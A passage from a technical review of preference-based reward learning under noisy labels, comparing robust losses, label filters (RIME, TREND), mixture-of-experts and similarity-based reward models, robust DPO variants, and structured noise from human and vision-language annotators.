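A robust loss limits the influence of suspicious labels gradually, without deciding which to discard. The simplest is the absolute error that ERL-VLM used, which is 2(1 − p) for a label with a predicted probability of p. The losses for a label and its opposite always add up to 2. If L is the loss on the correct label, random flips at rate e therefore give an average loss of

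(1 − e)L + e(2 − L) = (1 − 2e)L + 2e.

The last term is a constant, so as long as e is below 50% and the same for every pair, the best reward model is the same with or without the errors. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies this idea from classification research to preferences. Cross-entropy lacks this property because the sum of its two losses grows without limit as the model becomes confident.

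*RIME* added several robust training methods to PEBBLE and tested them with 30% of the labels wrong. The "pull" in the table is the size of the gradient with respect to the score gap when the model gives a label a probability of 0.01.

| Method | Pull at p = 0.01 | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PEBBLE) | 0.99 | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| Label smoothing | 0.94 | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
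| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.04 | 548 | 234 | 36.0% | 20.2% |
| Absolute error | 0.02 | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
| Dropping the largest losses | 0 if dropped | 572 | 295 | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 0 | 741 | 301 | 80.0% | 58.5% |

Label smoothing barely helped, as in B-Pref. It leaves a flipped label's pull on the model almost unchanged. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers makes the same adjustment to the model's prediction instead of the label, which cuts the pull in this example to 0.15.

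Truncated cross-entropy keeps only the first four terms of the series −log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …, which caps the loss at 2.08. The two robust losses helped on all four tasks, though the absolute error's gain on Walker was small. Their drawback is that a label the model strongly disagrees with has little influence, even if it is correct.

Simply dropping the labels with the largest losses nearly matched RIME on Quadruped and Button Press. But the researchers let the dropped share grow to 30%, the true error rate, which a real user would need an audit to know. Results also varied widely between runs (RIME's standard deviation on Hammer was 42 points), so the ranking of the best methods is uncertain.

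### TREND: three models that choose each other's data

A reward model that selects its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes, as can one that produces its own pseudo-labels. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) uses three reward models to try to prevent this. Each picks the 60% of a batch on which its loss is smallest. The first model's choices train the second, the second's train the third, and the third's train the first. The models start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they are less likely to share a mistake.

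On a hammering task with 40% random errors, about 80% of the labels that TREND selected were correct. Out of 100 labels, it would therefore keep 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, and discard 12 correct and 28 wrong ones. By the earlier formula, the 60 kept labels are worth about 22 clean labels, while the original 100 are worth only 4. The actual gain is probably smaller, because the wrong labels that pass a filter are those that resemble correct ones.

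TREND also trains the policy to imitate one to three expert demonstrations before reinforcement learning starts, and keeps training on them alongside the policy's own experience. With 40% of labels wrong on Button Press, PEBBLE failed completely. Selecting data with three models raised success to about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised it to about 90%. Adding only the demonstration to PEBBLE prevented complete failure but did not make it competitive. RIME also fell short of TREND when given the same demonstrations. On Hammer, letting each model select its own training data worked better than not filtering, but worse than letting it select data for another model.

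Huang and colleagues then replaced the scripted teacher with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024. On the drawer-opening task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong. RL-VLM-F, which uses such labels without filtering them, succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration, while TREND reached about 90%. On Hammer and Button Press, up to 50% of the labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly.

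No filter of this kind can work when half the labels are wrong, because correct labels are then no more common than wrong ones. In the Adroit datasets that Yang and colleagues checked, 55% and 60% of human labels contradicted the reward, so a filter might remove the labels that agree with the reward.

### Several rewards instead of one

Other methods change the reward model so that wrong or conflicting labels do less damage. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, copy labels from one robot task to another and expect some copies to be wrong. Their reward model therefore represents uncertainty by predicting a mean and a variance for each reward.

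*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward models, called experts, on top of a shared network. For each segment, a gating network assigns the experts weights that add up to 1, and the reward is the weighted average of their outputs. If the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and the experts' rewards are 1, 0, 0 and −1, the result is 0.6. An extra loss discourages the gating network from relying on one expert for everything.

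The paper presents this as a way to handle annotators with different standards, but the gate receives only the segment, not the annotator's identity. The model therefore predicts the same probability for two people who give opposite answers about the same pair. It can apply different standards to different kinds of behaviour, for example by giving more weight to balance in slow segments and to progress in fast ones, but it cannot learn what each person wants.

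On six offline walking and running datasets with crowdsourced labels, PrefMoE averaged about 84, compared with 77 for the same network with one expert, 67 for an offline version of RIME and 61 for a plain reward model. The last two score each step separately, while PrefMoE scores a whole sequence, so much of its lead over them is unrelated to noise. Reversing more labels at random tests robustness to noise more directly. Each additional 10 percentage points of reversed labels lowered PrefMoE's score by about 3.4 points, the single-expert network's by 6.8 and offline RIME's by 2.5. RIME's filter therefore worked as designed, although RIME started from a lower score.

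Yuan and colleagues argue that the filter also discards correct labels on close comparisons, but their evidence is weak. Offline RIME did worse than the plain reward model on three of five robot-arm tasks, but the averages were almost identical, at 62.5% and 62.7%. They also describe losses on most expert datasets in the text, but their results table shows small or moderate gains on all three.

### Rewarding similarity to preferred behaviour

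*Similarity as Reward Alignment* drops the Bradley–Terry model altogether. Its method, SARA, takes the pairs apart and puts every preferred segment in one set and every rejected one in another. It then works as follows:

1. One network converts each segment into a vector.
2. The program splits each set at random into two halves, and a second network summarises each half as a single vector.
3. Training moves the summaries of the two preferred halves closer together, does the same for the rejected halves, and pushes preferred summaries away from rejected ones. The split changes in every round.
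4. After training, SARA summarises the whole preferred set. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between that summary and the behaviour so far.

A simple average shows why sets tolerate wrong labels. If good segments have a value of 1, bad ones have a value of 0, and 20% of the labels are wrong, the preferred set averages 0.8 and the rejected set 0.2. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6 but keeps the right sign, and no single label has an outsized influence. SARA's networks can do better than an average by giving less weight to segments that do not resemble the rest of their set.

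Splitting the pairs also loses information. A mediocre segment paired with a terrible one goes into the preferred set, while a very good segment paired with a slightly better one goes into the rejected set.

The tests used human labels for six offline datasets, with a further share of the labels reversed at random. The figures are average scores over the six datasets, with eight runs for each. Preference Transformer is a Bradley–Terry reward model that reads whole sequences.

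| Labels reversed | SARA | Preference Transformer | Same, dropping the largest losses | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 77 | 75 | 70 |
| 10% | 78 | 77 | 74 | 68 |
| 20% | 78 | 67 | 71 | 55 |
| 40% | 71 | 61 | 64 | 52 |

SARA's advantage appears mainly at label error rates of 20% and above. At 20%, replacing its set summaries with a Bradley–Terry model trained on individual segments lowered the score from 83 to 64 on one Hopper dataset and from 76 to 57 on one Walker2d dataset. The change made almost no difference on two datasets with expert recordings.

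They report p-values below 0.01 against every other method. The test treats the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate as independent, but the four error rates for each dataset share the same recordings and original labels, so the true uncertainty is larger. One of the six datasets, Walker2d's medium-expert data, is also a weak test of learning from preferences. SARA scored 108 on it with no labels reversed and 109 with 40% reversed, and the VOTP experiments described earlier reached 101 with zero rewards.

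### The same problem in language models

Language-model researchers have adapted DPO to noisy labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for robust DPO, which assumes that annotators flip each label with a known probability ε:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) L(label) − ε L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss on the label minus 0.33 times the loss on its opposite. On average, it equals the loss that clean labels would give. The correction strengthens suspicious labels rather than weakening them. For a label with a probability of 0.01, the gradient weight rises from 0.99 to 1.32. Correct labels also gain weight, and the effects of the errors cancel on average. At ε = 0.5, the method fails because its denominator is zero.

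In simulations from October 2026, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured the relative error in each method's fitted parameters. Its method reduced this error by 0.25 compared with plain DPO when labels were flipped at random, and by 0.14 when the flips depended on the features of the answers. Its advantage over robust DPO was only about 0.03 in both cases. DPO with label smoothing did slightly worse than plain DPO. The researchers tuned every method on clean validation data, which a team with noisy labels may not have. Reversing clear-cut errors corrected more labels but did not make the fitted parameters more accurate.

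On real text, Xu and colleagues found that plain DPO lost performance fastest as more labels were flipped, smoothed and robust DPO were in between, and their own flip estimator did best. The simulated flips were related to answer length, which is one of the estimator's inputs, so the test suited their method. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports less consistent gains. Its method beat plain DPO at every noise level when reward models scored the answers. When a language model judged them, it generally did worse than plain DPO with little noise and better with 60% of labels flipped. At that level most labels are wrong, so a method can do better just by learning less from them.

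*RLTHF* (2025) used a cruder correction. It trained a reward model on all the human labels in two datasets and reversed every label that the model contradicted, which was 25% of one dataset and 20% of the other. DPO did better overall when trained on the altered labels than on the originals. This is like lowering RIME's upper threshold to a probability of 50%, but with a much larger dataset to train the reward model.

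### Errors that follow a pattern

Random flips are still the usual test. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for instance, compares methods with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. But real annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this with a noise function N(A, B), the probability that the annotator reverses the label for a particular pair. If T is the probability that an ideal teacher prefers A, the noisy teacher prefers A with probability

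T(1 − N) + (1 − T)N.

When N, the probability of a wrong label, is constant, errors are uniform across pairs of segments. In similarity noise, N is the smaller of 1 and 1/d², where d is the distance between the two segments. A pair with d² = 4 has a 25% chance of a wrong label, and a pair with d² = 20 has a 5% chance. Other types of noise depend on the torques at the robot's joints or on the reward model's own predictions.

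The table gives final returns on HalfCheetah with 40% of labels wrong, averaged over five runs.

| Type of noise | Where the wrong labels fall | RIME | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Anywhere | 309 | 234 |
| Distance | Similar segments | 270 | 231 |
| Encoded distance | Segments that a neural network encodes similarly | 212 | 239 |
| Magnitude | Segments with different joint torques | 114 | 135 |
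| Margin | Segments with similar predicted returns | 2 | 188 |
| Distance + margin | Similar segments with similar predicted returns | 0.04 | 280 |
| Encoded distance + margin | Similar encodings and similar predicted returns | 251 | 344 |
| Magnitude + margin | Different torques but similar predicted returns | 79 | 56 |
| Adversarial | Wherever a wrong label contradicts the reward model least | 26 | – |

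RIME's filter doesn't catch margin noise. When two segments have similar predicted returns, the model gives either label a probability near 50%, so a wrong label has a loss of about 0.69, which is below even RIME's strictest reported threshold of 0.71.

Margin noise affects pairs that the current reward model scores almost equally. Early in training, these include many pairs where one segment is much better, so the harm from margin noise need not conflict with the earlier finding that errors on near-ties do little harm. Distance noise mostly affects pairs that really are close, and it did far less damage.

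RIME's filter probably worsened its collapse under the distance and margin hybrid, since PEBBLE scored 280 without any filter. Once wrong labels have shaped the reward model, the correct labels contradict it, and RIME drops or reverses them. The comparison is not exact, because margin noise depends on each algorithm's own reward model, so the two received different wrong labels. HalfCheetah is also the most extreme case. On Walker, RIME scored higher under the same hybrid (170) than under uniform errors (120).

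Li and colleagues report that RIME did not rank first among four methods in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The other three methods, PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, have no filter. The final returns in the paper's tables give lower shares of 81%, 50% and 28%. Four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME was still a better choice than any one of the others on Walker and Quadruped. The results do show that a filter's success with random flips does not guarantee success with structured errors.

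If the user knows where errors fall, removing the pairs most likely to be mislabeled helps. On Walker with distance noise, the researchers removed the most similar pairs, up to the known error rate, and consistently beat RIME alone. When the rate was unknown, learning from only the least similar half of the pairs helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. A user can find out where errors fall by breaking down an audit's errors by segment type and reward gap.

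### Wrong labels from Qwen

Li and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen 2.5 VL, an open vision-language model, as the annotator. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, they compared each model's labels with those of a scripted teacher that had the same error rate but made uniform errors. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Model size | Wrong labels | Return with Qwen's labels | Return with uniform errors |
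|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |

The smallest model's labels were wrong almost half the time, but the agent still learned. Most of the mistakes were on similar images, such as two poles leaning at nearly the same angle in opposite directions. If the model had guessed on similar images and answered correctly on all others, about 92% of the pairs would have had to be similar to produce this error rate. The few clear comparisons were apparently enough for this easy task. Training failed when errors at the same rate were spread uniformly across all pairs, which would also affect the clear comparisons.

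With the larger models, the agent did worse with Qwen's labels than with uniform errors, but the researchers ran those models with only one seed, so chance could explain the difference. On a harder task, moving a football into a goal with a robot arm, the models' error rates were 46%, 36% and 30%, and no agent solved it. In one example, the model failed to detect that the ball was already in the goal. Such a mistake can reverse a comparison between success and failure, so it is much more harmful than confusing two similar angles.

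### Checking what a filter removes

A sample of a filter's decisions can show whether the filter will help, which an error rate cannot do. An expert can relabel about 100 pairs from each of three groups (labels the filter keeps, drops and reverses) without knowing which group a pair came from.

If errors within each group are random, the formula for the value of noisy labels gives approximate limits for when to drop or reverse a small group of labels. Dropping the group helps only if its error rate is above 25% + e/2, where e is the error rate among the kept labels. Reversing it is better than dropping it only above 75% − e/2. With e = 20%, the limits are 35% and 65%. If only 25% of the dropped labels are wrong in that case, the reward model would probably learn more with them put back.
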